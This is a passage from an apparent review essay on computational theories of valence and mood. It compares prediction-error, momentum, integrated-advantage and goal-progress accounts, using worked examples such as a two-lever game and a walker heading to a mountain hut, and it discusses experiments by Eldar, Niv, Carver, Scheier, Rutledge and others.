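Theorists who equate pleasure with prediction error can say that a daily shower still feels good because nobody predicts it perfectly. But random errors would cancel out, so the prediction would have to be too low every time. This could happen if the brain's predictor failed to tell two situations apart. Suppose the shower is worth 10 and the cold corridor on the way there is worth 6, and the predictor assigns 8 to both. The shower then brings an error of +2 every morning and the corridor one of −2,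 and learning never removes them. But the person can tell the shower from the corridor, so this explanation requires the predictor to have much less information than the person does, and none of these theorists gives evidence of that.

Another reply is that the pleasure comes earlier, as it did with the light in the lever game. Broekens describes a lottery player whose numbers come up one by one. Each match brings some joy before any money arrives, so a wrong last number can be bitterly disappointing. Students who have convinced themselves they will fail an exam feel slightly less bad when they do. This explains anticipation well, but it places the pleasure of the shower before the shower, whereas the bather enjoys the water itself. Likewise, if the nurse's announcement had produced the whole error, the needle wouldn't hurt, but it does.

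When a shower comes at seven every morning, there may be no earlier moment at which the bather learns anything new about it. The value of the bather's state rises as seven approaches because the reward is getting closer. With a reward of 10 and a discount of 0.9, it goes from 8.1 to 9 to 10. The error at each step is still zero (0.9 × 9 − 8.1, then 0.9 × 10 − 9) because the bather predicted the rise.

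Changing the standard of comparison accounts better for expected pleasures and pains. With Schroeder's average over the past, a daily shower can be pleasant every day because it is better than most of the hours around it. Berg's comparison of outcomes with goals likewise allows an expected penalty to feel bad. However, neither measure is the TD error. If the goal is a fixed amount of reward, Berg's measure is just reward with a different zero. With a goal of 0, for example, an expected penalty of −10 gives a valence of −10, the same as if valence were reward.

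Berg also cites an experiment in which volunteers received the same heat and the same dose of a painkiller throughout. Expecting the drug to work doubled its benefit, and expecting harm eliminated it. Berg takes this as evidence that the brain judges pain against a reference point that expectations help to set. But the result raises the same difficulty as Carruthers's wine example, since the feeling moved towards the expectation rather than away from it.

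The remaining reply is to limit the claim. Daswani and Leike can say that the shower is pleasant because of its reward but doesn't make the bather happier. Broekens likewise treats pain and sweetness as inputs to the reward and reserves the TD error for emotions. The shower and the injection are then no longer counterexamples, but the TD error explains only part of valence. Tastes and aches are also pleasant or unpleasant, so the account needs reward to explain them, which raises the question of what determines reward's zero point.

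Even the narrower claim has trouble explaining contentment. People who live predictable lives among friends they have had for decades often call themselves happy, though their prediction errors should be close to zero. Broekens grants that a world full of dependable rewards would feel "very comfortable" but bring little joy. His theory doesn't cover moods, but he tentatively suggests that a mood might be the value of a person's current situation, and emotions the errors that change it.

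## Mood as change in expected value

Eldar and colleagues propose that mood is a running average of recent prediction errors, so a good mood lasts while rewards exceed expectations and fades once expectations catch up. Broekens instead suggests that mood is the value of a person's situation, which would mean that a secure and comfortable life feels good for as long as it lasts.

### Mood as momentum

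An average of prediction errors measures how fast rewards are rising. Suppose a lever's payout rises by 0.1 every round and the agent's learning rate is 0.1. The agent's estimate falls behind the payout until the gap between them, which is the prediction error, reaches 1. The agent then raises its estimate by 0.1 × 1 each round, matching the rise in the payout, so the error stays at 1. If the payout rose by 0.2 a round, the error would settle at 2. When the payout stops rising, the error returns to zero, however high the payout is. Carrillo and colleagues therefore describe mood in these models as converging on the rate of change of available reward. Eldar and colleagues call this rate momentum.

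It is useful to track because rewards often change together, as they do for the foraging animal whose trees all bear more fruit after rain. Eldar and colleagues have the animal add its mood $m$ to each new error:

$$v_s \leftarrow v_s + \eta\,(r - v_s + k\,m)$$

$$m \leftarrow m + \eta_m\,\big((r - v_s) - m\big)$$

Here $v_s$ is the expected reward from tree $s$, $k$ sets how strongly mood affects the perceived reward, and $\eta_m$ is the rate at which mood changes. Suppose every tree used to give 10 fruits and now gives 14, with $\eta = 0.1$, $\eta_m = 0.5$ and $k = 1$. At the first tree the error is 4 and the mood is neutral, so the estimate rises by 0.4. The mood is now 2, so the second tree's estimate rises by 0.1 × (4 + 2) = 0.6. The third tree's estimate rises by 0.7. Without mood, each estimate would have risen by only 0.4. The animal learns faster without working out that it rained,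 or which trees the rain reached.

The same shortcut misleads the animal when the sources of reward are unrelated. People gamble more on a surprisingly sunny day, although sunshine doesn't affect the odds. Eldar and colleagues accept such errors because the shortcut helps the animal adapt quickly when conditions really are changing.

The proposal also requires recent events to count for more than old ones, because an average dominated by the distant past would be a poor measure of the current trend. *The temporal representation of experience in subjective mood* describes this as the standard account and challenges it with evidence that early events in a session influence reported mood more than recent ones do. If that holds outside the laboratory, people's reports of their mood are a poor guide to momentum, even if the brain tracks it elsewhere.

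### A spin of the wheel

In *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*, Eldar and Niv (2015) tested whether mood changes how much a reward seems worth. Their 56 volunteers played three games on slot machines that paid 25 cents or nothing. Each game had three new machines, which paid with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the players had to find the better ones by trial and error. Between the first two games, they watched a wheel of fortune that the experimenters had fixed so that half the players won $7 and half lost $7. In a final game without feedback, the players chose between machines from different games, including pairs with identical odds.

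On a scale from −5 to 5, the winners' mood rose by 0.38 on average and the losers' fell by 0.97, but the difference was no longer significant by the third game. The players had filled in a questionnaire about hypomanic traits, which predicts frequent mood swings and the risk of bipolar disorder. High scorers who had won preferred the machines they encountered after the wheel, and high scorers who had lost preferred the ones they encountered before it. Low scorers showed neither preference. Among high scorers, the striatum, a brain area whose activity tracks prediction errors, also responded more strongly to payouts after a win on the wheel and more weakly after a loss.

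The wheel didn't bias the players' estimates of how often each machine paid. This fits the idea that mood changed how good a payout seemed, but not how often players remembered getting one. The effect on choices was statistically marginal, though, with a p-value of 0.05 in each of Eldar and Niv's two groups, of 30 and 26 people.

The bias's absence in the low scorers is harder for the theory to explain. If letting mood affect how reward is perceived is an efficient way to learn, emotionally stable people should do it too. Their bias may be too weak for a short experiment to detect, or the bias may be useful only in environments less artificial than a slot-machine game. Eldar and Niv also point out that the wheel could have changed the players' mood and their perception of payouts separately, in which case mood did not cause the bias.

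*Value-based decision-making between affective and non-affective memories* reports two later experiments with a wheel of fortune. The outcome of the spin again changed people's mood, but it had no significant effect on how often they picked the better of the available shapes in the following blocks. These choices are a weak test of the theory, because a good mood that inflates every payout raises the value of good and bad options alike.

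### When mood feeds on itself

Good outcomes improve mood, and a good mood makes the next outcome seem better. Eldar and Niv modelled this loop by letting mood $m$, which runs from −1 to 1, multiply the reward:

$$r_{\text{perceived}} = r \times f^{\,m}$$

If $f = 1$, mood has no effect. If $f = 1.2$, a reward of 10 seems like 12 in the best possible mood and about 8.3 in the worst. In a simulation, an agent received a reward of 10 on 500 trials in a row. With $f = 1$ it learned to expect 10 and its mood settled. With $f = 1.2$ its mood went up and down although the reward never changed. Early surprises put it in a good mood, and it came to expect more than 10. Once its mood had faded, 10 was a disappointment. The disappointments lowered its mood, which made 10 seem even smaller, until its expectations had dropped so far that 10 was a pleasant surprise again.

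Eldar and Niv derive the point at which these swings stop dying out:

$$f > e^{\frac{1}{r}\left(1 + \frac{\eta_v}{\eta_h}\right)}$$

where $\eta_v$ is the learning rate for expectations and $\eta_h$ is the rate at which mood changes. With a reward of 10 and equal rates, the threshold is about 1.22, close to the value at which they saw swings in the simulation. If expectations adjust three times as fast as mood, it rises to about 1.49. If the reward is 20, it falls to about 1.11. So quick learning steadies mood, and high stakes unsettle it. The model offers an explanation of the cycles in bipolar disorder, but those cycles usually last months, and an experiment with one spin of a wheel can't show whether they arise this way.

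Michely, Eldar and colleagues (2020), in *A mechanistic account of serotonin’s impact on mood*, used a drug to look for the same loop. They gave 64 healthy volunteers a daily dose of either a placebo or citalopram for a week. Citalopram is an SSRI, a common type of antidepressant that acts on the brain chemical serotonin. In repeated sessions, the volunteers learned which images were likely to pay three pence. Each also won £7–£9 on a wheel of fortune in one session and lost a similar amount in another.

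Citalopram didn't change the volunteers' mood after wins or losses, and it didn't make them better or worse at learning. It did change the link between mood and learning. Volunteers on citalopram had a stronger preference than those on placebo for images they had learned about after a win, but the two groups didn't differ in how a loss affected their preferences. Michely and colleagues suggest that this is why antidepressants take weeks to work, because each good event would slightly raise the value of the next and mood would improve gradually.

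Their volunteers weren't depressed, and the experiment was too short to show a gradual improvement. The model also has a problem, because in Eldar and Niv's equations the error that raises mood also raises the expectation. Expectations can't rise for ever, so positive and negative errors have to cancel in the long run, however strongly mood affects how good rewards seem. People whose rewards all seemed a little better would come to expect that. The feedback between mood and reward can therefore explain why mood climbs for some weeks, but a lasting improvement needs another cause.

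Eldar and colleagues suggest that people may learn at different rates from good and bad surprises. If an agent learns twice as fast from disappointments as from wins, its estimate for the left lever, which pays 10 on eight rounds in ten, hovers around 6.7. The true value is 8, so its average error stays at about +1.3 however long it plays. An agent that learns twice as fast from wins expects about 8.9, and its average error is −0.9. Eldar and colleagues suggest that most people learn faster from bad surprises, which would explain why a mildly good mood and a dislike of risk are both common. They also suggest that the opposite pattern may contribute to depression.

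This partly answers the objection from contentment, because a cautious learner in an uncertain world is pleasantly surprised on average throughout its life. But the effect depends on uncertainty. If the lever gave a reward of exactly 8 every time, both agents would learn to expect 8 and their moods would be neutral, so the account explains contentment least well in people whose lives are most predictable. It also implies that some people are depressed because they expect too much, whereas depressed people tend to judge their prospects as worse than the evidence warrants. Eldar and colleagues could reply that the low mood came first and then lowered these people's expectations.

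### What a mood adds up

All of this assumes that mood adds up prediction errors. Vinckier, Rigoux and colleagues (2018) compared this assumption with simpler ones in *Neuro-computational account of how mood fluctuations arise and affect decision making*. Their volunteers alternated between two unrelated tasks. In one, they answered general-knowledge questions and were told whether they were right, while the experimenters secretly arranged easy and hard stretches to raise and lower their mood. In the other, they chose whether to try squeezing a handgrip with just the right force, for a stated gain if they succeeded and a stated loss if they failed. They got no feedback on the squeezes, so that the results wouldn't affect their mood.

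Twenty-three people rated their mood between tasks. Their mood was better during the easy stretches, and people in a better mood accepted more challenges than the stakes and the difficulty alone predicted. Another 23 did the tasks in a brain scanner. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in valuing things, was higher when the model predicted a better mood, and people then gave more weight to the possible gain. Activity in the anterior insula, which responds to unpleasant events, was higher when the model predicted a worse mood, and people then gave more weight to the possible loss. A good mood therefore seems to change how much possible gains matter relative to possible losses, and may not just make rewards seem larger.

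The model that best explained the ratings added up the quiz feedback and used no prediction errors. It gave older answers less weight, weighted right and wrong answers differently, and included the same loop by which a good mood makes feedback seem better. Vinckier and colleagues had expected both expectations and prediction errors to matter. The result is only weak evidence against the momentum theory, because if a player's expectation of answering correctly hardly changes during a session, the feedback and the error differ by a nearly constant amount, and it is hard to tell them apart using the ratings.

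### Integrated advantage

Bennett, Davidson and Niv (2022), in *A Model of Mood as Integrated Advantage*, propose that a mood adds up how good the agent's actions were compared with what it usually does. In their model the valence of a mood is a leaky integral of advantages, meaning a running total that drains away a little at each step:

$$M \leftarrow \lambda M + A(s,a)$$

$\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the old total that carries over. The model includes averaged prediction errors as a special case, because an action's advantage is the average error against $V$ that the action produces. In the lever game, the half-and-half agent's error against $V$ is +5 when the left lever pays and −5 when it doesn't. The left lever pays eight times in ten, so the average error is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = +3, which is the left lever's advantage.

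The theories make different predictions when errors are measured against $Q$, the value of the particular lever, as in models like Eldar and Niv's that keep a separate expectation for each machine. Suppose the half-and-half agent happens to pull the left lever five times in a row and wins four times. Its errors against $Q$ are +2 for each win and −8 for the loss, which add up to zero, so if mood tracks these errors, it should be neutral. But its advantage is +3 on every pull, so on the integrated-advantage theory it should be in a good mood, because it has been choosing better than it usually does.

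How much better depends on how often the agent makes that choice:

| Probability of pulling left | V | Advantage of left | Advantage of right | Error against Q when left pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.4 | +0.6 | −5.4 | +2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | +3 | −3 | +2 |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | +5.4 | −0.6 | +2 |

The odds on the levers are the same in every row. Only the agent's habits differ, and they change the advantages a great deal but don't affect the error against $Q$. For an agent that nearly always pulls the left lever, pulling it again has a small advantage, and a rare pull of the right lever has a large negative advantage.

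People's intuitions about regret follow a similar pattern. Kahneman and Miller's *Norm Theory* (1986) describes two men who are each robbed by a hitchhiker they picked up. One often gives lifts to hitchhikers and the other almost never does. Most people think the man who almost never gives lifts will feel worse. The advantage explains why, since an action with a bad result has a more negative advantage when the agent would normally have done something else. Bennett and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why people tend to regret a harmful action more than an equally harmful failure to act, if doing nothing is the more usual choice.

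The payoff of the option not chosen matters too. Suppose the half-and-half agent pulls the left lever and wins 10, then learns that the right lever would also have paid 10. Either choice was worth 10, so the advantage of its choice is zero and the win should do little for its mood. If the right lever would have paid nothing, the advantage is 10 − 5 = +5. The error against $Q$ is +2 in both cases. Experiments on momentary feelings can test whether people's ratings contain such a term.

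Bennett and colleagues also give this mood a job, which differs from the one in the momentum theory. Eldar's foraging animal uses its mood to learn faster what the trees are worth, whereas an integrated-advantage agent uses it to learn faster what to do. Many reinforcement learners adjust their policy directly, with an update of the form

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

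where $\theta$ stands for the settings that determine the policy, $\alpha$ is a step size, and the last factor is the change in those settings that would make the action just taken more likely. A positive advantage pushes the policy towards the action and a negative one pushes it away. Single updates are noisy, so engineers often add momentum, which means carrying part of every earlier push into the present one. Full momentum requires the agent to store a past push for each setting. A cheaper approximation is to store one number, the running total of past advantages, and add it to the current advantage. That number is $M$.

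The approximation works well while the agent keeps doing similar things, because the earlier pushes point the same way as the new one. It can go wrong when the agent switches actions. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.9 and the half-and-half agent pulls the left lever twice, so $M$ is 0.9 × 3 + 3 = 5.7. If it then tries the right lever, the carried-over mood of about 5.1 outweighs the advantage of −3, and the update makes the agent more likely to pull the worse lever. A good mood would encourage whatever the agent did next, as it encourages the gambler on a sunny day.

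Moods that don't come from choices, such as those caused by music, sunshine or a wheel of fortune, fit the model less naturally. The model can still treat a lucky spin as an outcome that beat $V$, but with no alternative action available, the advantage is just a prediction error. The model also predicts that people with consistently excellent habits are in no better a mood, on average, than people with consistently terrible ones, because an agent that always pulls the left lever has the same average advantage, zero, as one that always pulls the right.

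### Different quantities for different emotions

In *Emotions as computations* (2023), Emanuel and Eldar argue that emotions evaluate states, actions and uncertain prospects, with a separate pair of emotions for each.

| Emotions | What they evaluate | Closest quantity in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure and pain | An outcome | Reward |
| Happiness and sadness | An outcome against what the person had learned to expect | Prediction error and the change in expected value |
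| Contentment and frustration | The person's own actions | Something like the advantage |
| Gratitude and anger | Other people's actions | The same comparison, for someone else's action |
| Desire and hope, fear and anxiety | Uncertain future outcomes, good or bad | The value of outcomes that may happen |

Suppose the half-and-half agent pulls the right lever and gets nothing. The reward is 0, so under this scheme there is no pleasure. The outcome is 5 below what the agent expected before choosing, which is a reason for sadness. The lever was 3 worse than the agent's average choice, which is a reason for frustration. If a friend had pulled it on the agent's behalf, the agent might be angry.

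The scheme explains how someone can enjoy a meal while being sad, or be happy with a result but frustrated at how clumsily they got it. Like Daswani and Leike, it separates pleasure from prediction error, so it can explain why an expected hot shower is still pleasant. Emanuel and Eldar based it on a review of research on what causes each emotion and what each one leads people to do. They assigned one computation to each pair of emotions partly for simplicity, but people use emotion words more loosely. People are frustrated by rain and delayed trains, which aren't their own actions, and Hyvärinen uses "frustration" for any reward that fails to arrive. Because the scheme has so many quantities, it could also fit almost any pattern of feelings after the fact. An experiment can test it by changing one quantity while holding the others fixed, for example by letting a computer choose the lever.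 The agent would then have the same reward and surprise but no action of its own to judge, so a loss should leave it just as sad but less frustrated.

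## Valence as progress toward goals

Expected results can still frustrate someone who has a target to meet. The always-left agent expects and gets an average of 8 points a pull, but that is too few if it needs 9 a pull to win a prize. Carver and Scheier (1990), in *Origins and Functions of Positive and Negative Affect*, proposed that feelings depend on this kind of shortfall or surplus. Their proposal comes from control theory, the study of systems that use feedback to correct their own errors.

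### Two feedback loops

Suppose a walker wants to reach a mountain hut. One feedback loop compares her position with the hut's and steers her to reduce the distance, much as a thermostat acts on the gap between the temperature and its setting. Carver and Scheier add a second loop, which compares how fast the distance is shrinking with a required speed. She feels the result as pleasant or unpleasant. If she needs to cover 4 km an hour, she feels good at 5, neutral at 4 and bad at 3.

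If $D_t$ is the distance left at step $t$ and $\rho$ is the progress required per step, then

$$\text{valence} \propto (D_t - D_{t+1}) - \rho$$

On this theory, valence depends on progress toward a goal rather than on the distance left, so a walker who is 10 km from the hut and ahead of schedule feels better than one who is 1 km away but slowed by a limp.

In *On the Self-Regulation of Behavior* (1998), Carver and Scheier say that the required speed of progress can come from a deadline, from competition with others or from a personal timetable. This speed affects people's feelings only if they adopt it as their standard. Medical students who master new material every week can still feel bad, because their degree programme requires them to master it faster. Someone who demands more of herself after each success will enjoy each success only briefly, so rising standards are one possible cause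 of hedonic adaptation.

### One agent, three targets

Suppose the always-left agent needs 100 points from 20 pulls, which is 5 per pull. It earns 8 on average, so it has a lasting surplus of 3, although its mean prediction error is zero. Changing only the target changes the surplus:

| Target for 20 pulls | Required per pull | Average earned | Average surplus | Mean prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
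| 100 | 5 | 8 | +3 | 0 |
| 160 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 180 | 9 | 8 | −1 | 0 |

If valence is the TD error, all three agents feel the same on average, but if it is progress toward a goal, the first is content and the last is frustrated throughout the game. Progress can therefore explain why people with predictable lives call themselves happy, since their lives may go better than they need them to even with few surprises. This was hard to explain with prediction errors.

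The theory also addresses the problem of the zero point. Subtracting 5 from every outcome lowers the equivalent target from 100 to 0 and the required rate from 5 to 0. The agent now earns 3 on average, so its surplus is still 3.

The theory's predictions depend on the period over which the agent measures its progress and on whether it recalculates the required rate as it goes. On a single pull, a win gives a surplus of +5 and a loss gives −5, so the surplus is the reward minus a constant. The surplus settles near 3 only over several pulls. After ten average pulls, the agent has 80 points and needs only 20 more, or 2 per pull. Its surplus is then 6 if it recalculates the required rate, but still 3 if it keeps the original one.

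### Does speed matter apart from level?

In *Velocity Relation*, Hsee and Abelson (1991) asked people how satisfied they would be with hypothetical outcomes, described in a questionnaire in one study and shown on a computer screen in another. People said they would be more satisfied when an outcome improved faster. For example, they preferred a salary that started at $75,000 and rose by 5% a year to a constant salary of $100,000, even when the constant salary paid more in total. But the salaries were hypothetical, and people may misjudge how they would feel about a real one.

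Lawrence, Carver and Scheier (2002), in *Velocity Toward Goal Attainment in Immediate Experience as a Determinant of Affect*, tested how invented feedback on an ambiguous task affected people's moods. Some people saw their scores rise, and others saw them fall to the same final score. Mood improved more in people whose scores rose. If one person scored 20, 30, 40 and 50 and another scored 80, 70, 60 and 50, the second would have a higher total and the same final score, so a theory that adds up rewards would wrongly predict a better mood for the second person. But the result doesn't favour progress over prediction errors, because someone whose scores keep rising is also likely to keep beating her expectations. The momentum theory of mood predicts the same result.

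*The Relative Weighting of Position and Velocity in Satisfaction* reports a questionnaire study in which satisfaction depended on the value of an outcome as well as its rate of change. The rate counted for more when the question described the outcome as a change, or when people controlled the outcome. If the wording of a question can change how much the rate counts, the answers may reflect how people think about satisfaction as well as how satisfied they feel.

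In *Reconsidering the Trade-off between Speed and Accuracy*, Beck, Scholer and colleagues (2024) tested whether people compare their speed of progress with a standard. All 92 participants progressed at the same speed in a simulated work task, but the experimenters led some to see it as slow. Those who felt slow were more frustrated, and people who were more frustrated also made more mistakes. Beck and colleagues call this the most direct test so far of what control theory predicts about speed. It is good evidence that the standard matters, but making people feel slow may change both the speed they think they need and the speed they expected.

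People seem to want a surplus partly because it predicts success, not only because they want to feel satisfied with their pace. An always-left agent has a better than 99.9% chance of reaching 100 points in 20 pulls, but only about a 21% chance of reaching 180. If reaching the target earns a prize, the agent with the easier target also represents a better future, so a theory that equates valence with represented value would also predict that this agent is content.

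Phan and Beck (2020), in *The Impact of Goal Progress Velocity on Affect*, removed most of this difference by giving people tasks they were almost certain to finish. In two experiments, with 147 and 179 people, faster progress led participants to expect more time for the next task. Expecting more time made them happier only if they thought the next task would be enjoyable (in one experiment) or would pay well (in the other). The result counts against the idea that beating the required speed feels good in itself, and it resembles what Daswani and Leike call good news. Carver and Scheier could reply that someone certain to finish hardly has a required speed to beat.

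The link between progress and feeling also appears in daily life. *Velocity Explains the Links between Personality States and Affect* (2017) reports two two-week studies in which people's feelings varied with how fast they thought they were progressing. The meta-analysis *Linking Goal Progress and Subjective Well-Being* combined 108 samples from 85 studies and found a correlation of 0.43 between successful goal pursuit and well-being. The correlation was larger when studies measured progress than when they measured reaching the goal, which fits a theory in which progress matters more than attainment. But well-being is broader than momentary valence, happier people may make faster progress, and probably few of these measures compared progress with a required rate.

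### Coasting

Carver and Scheier's theory predicts that falling behind on a goal feels bad and makes people try harder, while getting ahead feels good and makes them ease off, or "coast". The prediction about coasting is unusual, and it seems to conflict with Kahneman's description of pleasure as a "go" signal. In Carver's later version of the theory, feeling good signals that a goal can safely have lower priority for a while. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology gives the example of a student who is doing well in history and can therefore turn to maths.

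In *Pushing and Coasting in Dynamic Goal Pursuit*, Fulford, Johnson and colleagues (2010) looked for coasting in everyday life. Twelve people with bipolar disorder, none of them in a manic or depressive episode, and twelve people without a mood disorder each chose three goals, such as eating two healthy meals a day. Three times a day for 21 days, they rated their effort, their progress and the progress they expected next, on scales from 0 to 4. For each point of progress above expectation, effort then fell by 0.34, and for each point below, it rose by 0.25. People with bipolar disorder coasted less, with their effort falling by 0.19 compared with 0.50 for the others. Fulford and colleagues suggest that someone who doesn't let up after a success may keep pushing harder until the effort develops into mania.

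The drop in effort may simply be a return to a person's usual level. Suppose someone's usual effort is 2, and one afternoon she puts in 3. She makes more progress than she expected, then returns to 2. In the data, this looks like good progress followed by a drop in effort, even if her feelings played no part. Likewise, an unusually lazy afternoon would look like poor progress followed by a rise in effort. Fulford and colleagues also didn't measure feelings, so their study can't show that feeling good makes people coast.

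Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide who gets good feedback. In *On the mechanics of goal striving*, Thürmer, Scheier and Carver found that positive feedback on one goal made people feel better, and that they then eased off on that goal and did better on an alternative one. A second experiment showed that the feeling contributed to the change. These two experiments are the best evidence for coasting.

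Distance to the goal also seems to matter. In *Dynamics of multiple-goal pursuit* (2007), Louro, Pieters and Zeelenberg report a diary study and two experiments in which people who felt good about their progress eased off when they were near the goal, but could try harder when they were further away. This makes sense if people use good feelings to judge how likely they are to succeed. Near the goal, success is nearly certain and extra effort adds little, but early on, a good start is a reason to keep going.

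A longer study of patients also found the reverse of coasting. *Motivational and emotional determinants of health goal progress in inflammatory bowel disease* reports that patients who felt more positive at one survey thought they had made more progress by the next. Cheerful patients may judge their own progress more generously. Managing a chronic illness also never ends, so there may be no point at which easing off is safe.

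### When progress is a TD error

The hut shows exactly when the two theories agree. Suppose the walker gets a reward of −1 for every hour she is still on the path, with no discounting, and expects to walk $v$ km an hour. With $D$ km left, she expects $D/v$ more hours, so the value of her position is $-D/v$. If she covers $x$ km in the next hour, the TD error is

$$\delta = -1 - \frac{D-x}{v} + \frac{D}{v} = \frac{x - v}{v}$$

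If a walker expects to cover 4 km in an hour, covering 5 km gives a prediction error of +0.25, and covering 3 km gives −0.25. The error is her actual progress minus her expected progress, divided by a constant. Carver and Scheier's formula gives $x - \rho$, her actual speed minus the required speed. The two theories therefore always agree on the sign of her feelings if the required speed equals the expected speed and the value of her position depends only on how far she has left to go.

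The first condition fails whenever people need more, or less, than they expect. Suppose the walker must average 5 km an hour to arrive before dark but knows she can manage only 4. If she walks at 4, then each hour her TD error is zero, but she falls 1 km further short of the progress she needs. The TD theory implies that she feels bad only when she works out that she will be late, whereas the progress theory implies that she feels bad all the way to the hut. Most people would probably side with the progress theory, though a reward theorist could attribute her misery to walking in the dark.

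The second condition fails when value includes more than distance. If she passes a beautiful lake, the reward raises the TD error without bringing the hut any nearer. If her phone rings with bad news about her job, the value of her future falls, but her pace doesn't change. Carver and Scheier can account for these events only by giving her other goals that the events advance or set back.

Much of the evidence comes from cases where the two standards coincide. Fulford and colleagues used expected progress as the required rate, and they note the resemblance to dopamine neurons that respond to unexpected rewards. The lever game could provide a better test. Players who know the odds would all pull the left lever and rate their feelings throughout, but some would have a target of 100 points and others 180. Both groups would have the same expected points and average prediction error on each pull.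 The game would have to offer no prize for reaching the target, since a prize would also change the game's value.

### Learning progress

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber applied a similar idea to curiosity. He proposed rewarding a learning machine for improvements in its ability to predict or compress what it observes. Suppose its prediction error is 0 for a blank wall, 0.9 for the static on an untuned television and 0.8 for a new melody. After some practice, the error for the melody falls to 0.5 and the other two stay the same. The machine gets a reward of 0.3 for the melody and none for the wall or the static, so it returns to the melody until there is nothing left to learn. If it were rewarded for surprise alone, it would keep watching the static, because its prediction error there stays high.

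Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, classify curiosity as an intrinsic reward, meaning that it depends on the agent's history and its model of the world rather than on a resource such as food. Schmidhuber's learning progress is a rate of change that serves as a reward, and the theories of valence disagree about when it would feel pleasant. If valence is reward, any learning is pleasant. If valence is the TD error, learning is pleasant only when it is faster than the agent expected. If valence is progress in Carver and Scheier's sense, learning has to be faster than a required speed, so the medical students who learn a lot but too slowly get no pleasure from it.

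Comparing the speed of progress toward a goal with a required speed takes only a measure of distance, a clock and a standard, so a machine could do it too. Williams reviews attempts to find signals inside language models that track how well things are going.

### Feelings without a goal

A general theory of valence also has to cover feelings that can arise when a person isn't pursuing a related goal, such as the pain of stubbing a toe on the way to bed or the pleasure of smelling a lilac while walking past.

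Carver and Scheier's defenders could say that these feelings involve goals that people never consciously set. Moerland and colleagues describe a theory by the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls in which pain, taste and friendly touch specify generic goals, such as food, company and an intact body. Stubbing a toe would then be a sudden move away from an intact body. This explains the moment of impact well, but the toe goes on hurting after the damage has stopped. Suppose the pain falls from 8 to 6 out of 10 over the next minute. The body is moving towards the goal of being intact, so the minute should feel good unless recovery is slower than the required rate. People do feel relief as pain subsides, but a pain of 6 still hurts.

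The defender could claim that the required speed is high enough to make the minute unpleasant. But the only way to measure that speed would be to ask how much the toe hurts, so the theory would no longer predict anything about pain. The lilac raises the same problem, because one could always invent a goal that its smell serves. A goal explains a feeling only if there is other evidence for the goal, such as what the person chooses or works for.

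The theory is more plausible if it is limited to the feelings that arise while people pursue goals, as Broekens limits the TD error to emotions. Pain could still affect these feelings by slowing someone down, as when the walker sprains an ankle. She would feel bad both because the ankle hurts and because she is falling behind, and a painkiller that let her walk at full speed would remove both feelings. But if the hut's warden drove out to fetch her, she would be ahead of schedule and her ankle would still hurt.

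## What momentary happiness ratings track

People's ratings of how they feel depend on both the level of reward and how far it departs from what they expected. Surprise usually has a larger effect than reward level on ratings of momentary happiness, but reward level had a much larger effect in an experiment that asked people how a particular outcome made them feel.

### A certain sum or a gamble

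In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* (2014), Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues gave 26 volunteers 150 choices between a certain sum of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. In one round, a volunteer could take nothing or accept a gamble that would either win 65p or lose 36p. A chosen gamble stayed on the screen for six seconds before the outcome appeared. After every two or three rounds, the volunteers used a slider to rate how happy they were at that moment.

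The volunteers started with £20 and finished with £28.51 on average, but they didn't get happier. Their mean rating went from 60 to 54 out of 100, a change small enough to be chance. The formula that best fitted the ratings adds up three quantities from each round and gives older rounds less weight:

$$\text{happiness}_t = w_0 + w_1\sum_{j=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-j}CR_j + w_2\sum_{j=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-j}EV_j + w_3\sum_{j=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-j}RPE_j$$

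$CR_j$ is the certain sum if the volunteer took it in round $j$. If the volunteer gambled, $EV_j$ is the gamble's average payout and $RPE_j$ is the prediction error, the outcome minus that average. $\lambda$ is again the fraction that carries over from one round to the next, and the weights $w$ differ from person to person. The formula accounted for 47% of the variation in ratings for the average volunteer. All three weights were positive, and the weight on prediction errors was larger than the weight on expected value. The mean $\lambda$ was 0.61, so a reward from five rounds earlier had 8% of the effect of one just received.

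Vanhasbroeck, Devos and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with 50 people in *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*. On a scale from 0 to 100, a euro of certain reward raised happiness by 14 points, a euro of expected value by 6 and a euro of prediction error by 15. With these weights, accepting an even gamble for €1 or nothing adds 3 points, because its expected value is 50 cents. A win brings a prediction error of +50 cents and adds another 7.5 points. A loss brings an error of −50 cents and subtracts 7.5 points, so the player ends up 4.5 points less happy although she has lost no money.

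If the outcome is $r$, a gamble therefore contributes $6\,EV + 15\,(r - EV)$, which equals $15r - 9\,EV$. If happiness depended only on prediction errors, the contribution would be $15r - 15\,EV$, and a fully expected outcome would add nothing. If it depended only on reward, the contribution would be $15r$, whatever the expectation. The fitted formula lies between the two, with the expectation cancelling about 60% of the effect of a fully expected outcome.

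A defender of the TD error can still attribute all of these results to it. A round produces one error when the player sees the offer, because some rounds are better than usual, and another when the gamble ends. The positive weights on guaranteed amounts and expected values would then reflect good news rather than the level of reward. The defender would have to explain why news at the choice counts less than half as much as news at the outcome. This interpretation also predicts that a good offer should please people less when recent rounds have been good, which the gambling formula doesn't test.

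Higher expectations lower the pleasure of an outcome. In a further experiment with 21 people, Rutledge and colleagues hid the outcomes of half the gambles and showed the message "outcome added to total" instead. Choosing a gamble with a higher expected value made people happier even when they never learned the result. When they did learn it, their happiness rose with the amount they received and fell with the amount they had expected. A theory that equates valence with reward cannot explain why higher expectations reduced happiness.

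The formula also held for 18,420 unpaid people who played a 30-round version of the game for points on their phones and made over 200,000 ratings. Daswani and Leike based their test on this version. When Rutledge and colleagues divided the players into 92 groups, all three weights were positive in every group, and the weight on prediction errors was larger than the weight on expected value in all but one.

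In the replication by Vanhasbroeck and colleagues, the original formula fitted similarly well, explaining 54% of the variation, and the weights came out in the same order. But several rival formulas fitted about as well, so the replication didn't confirm that the original was better. For 20% of the players, the best formula included only outcomes, not expectations. The average weights therefore hide differences between people, some of whom may respond mostly to what they get.

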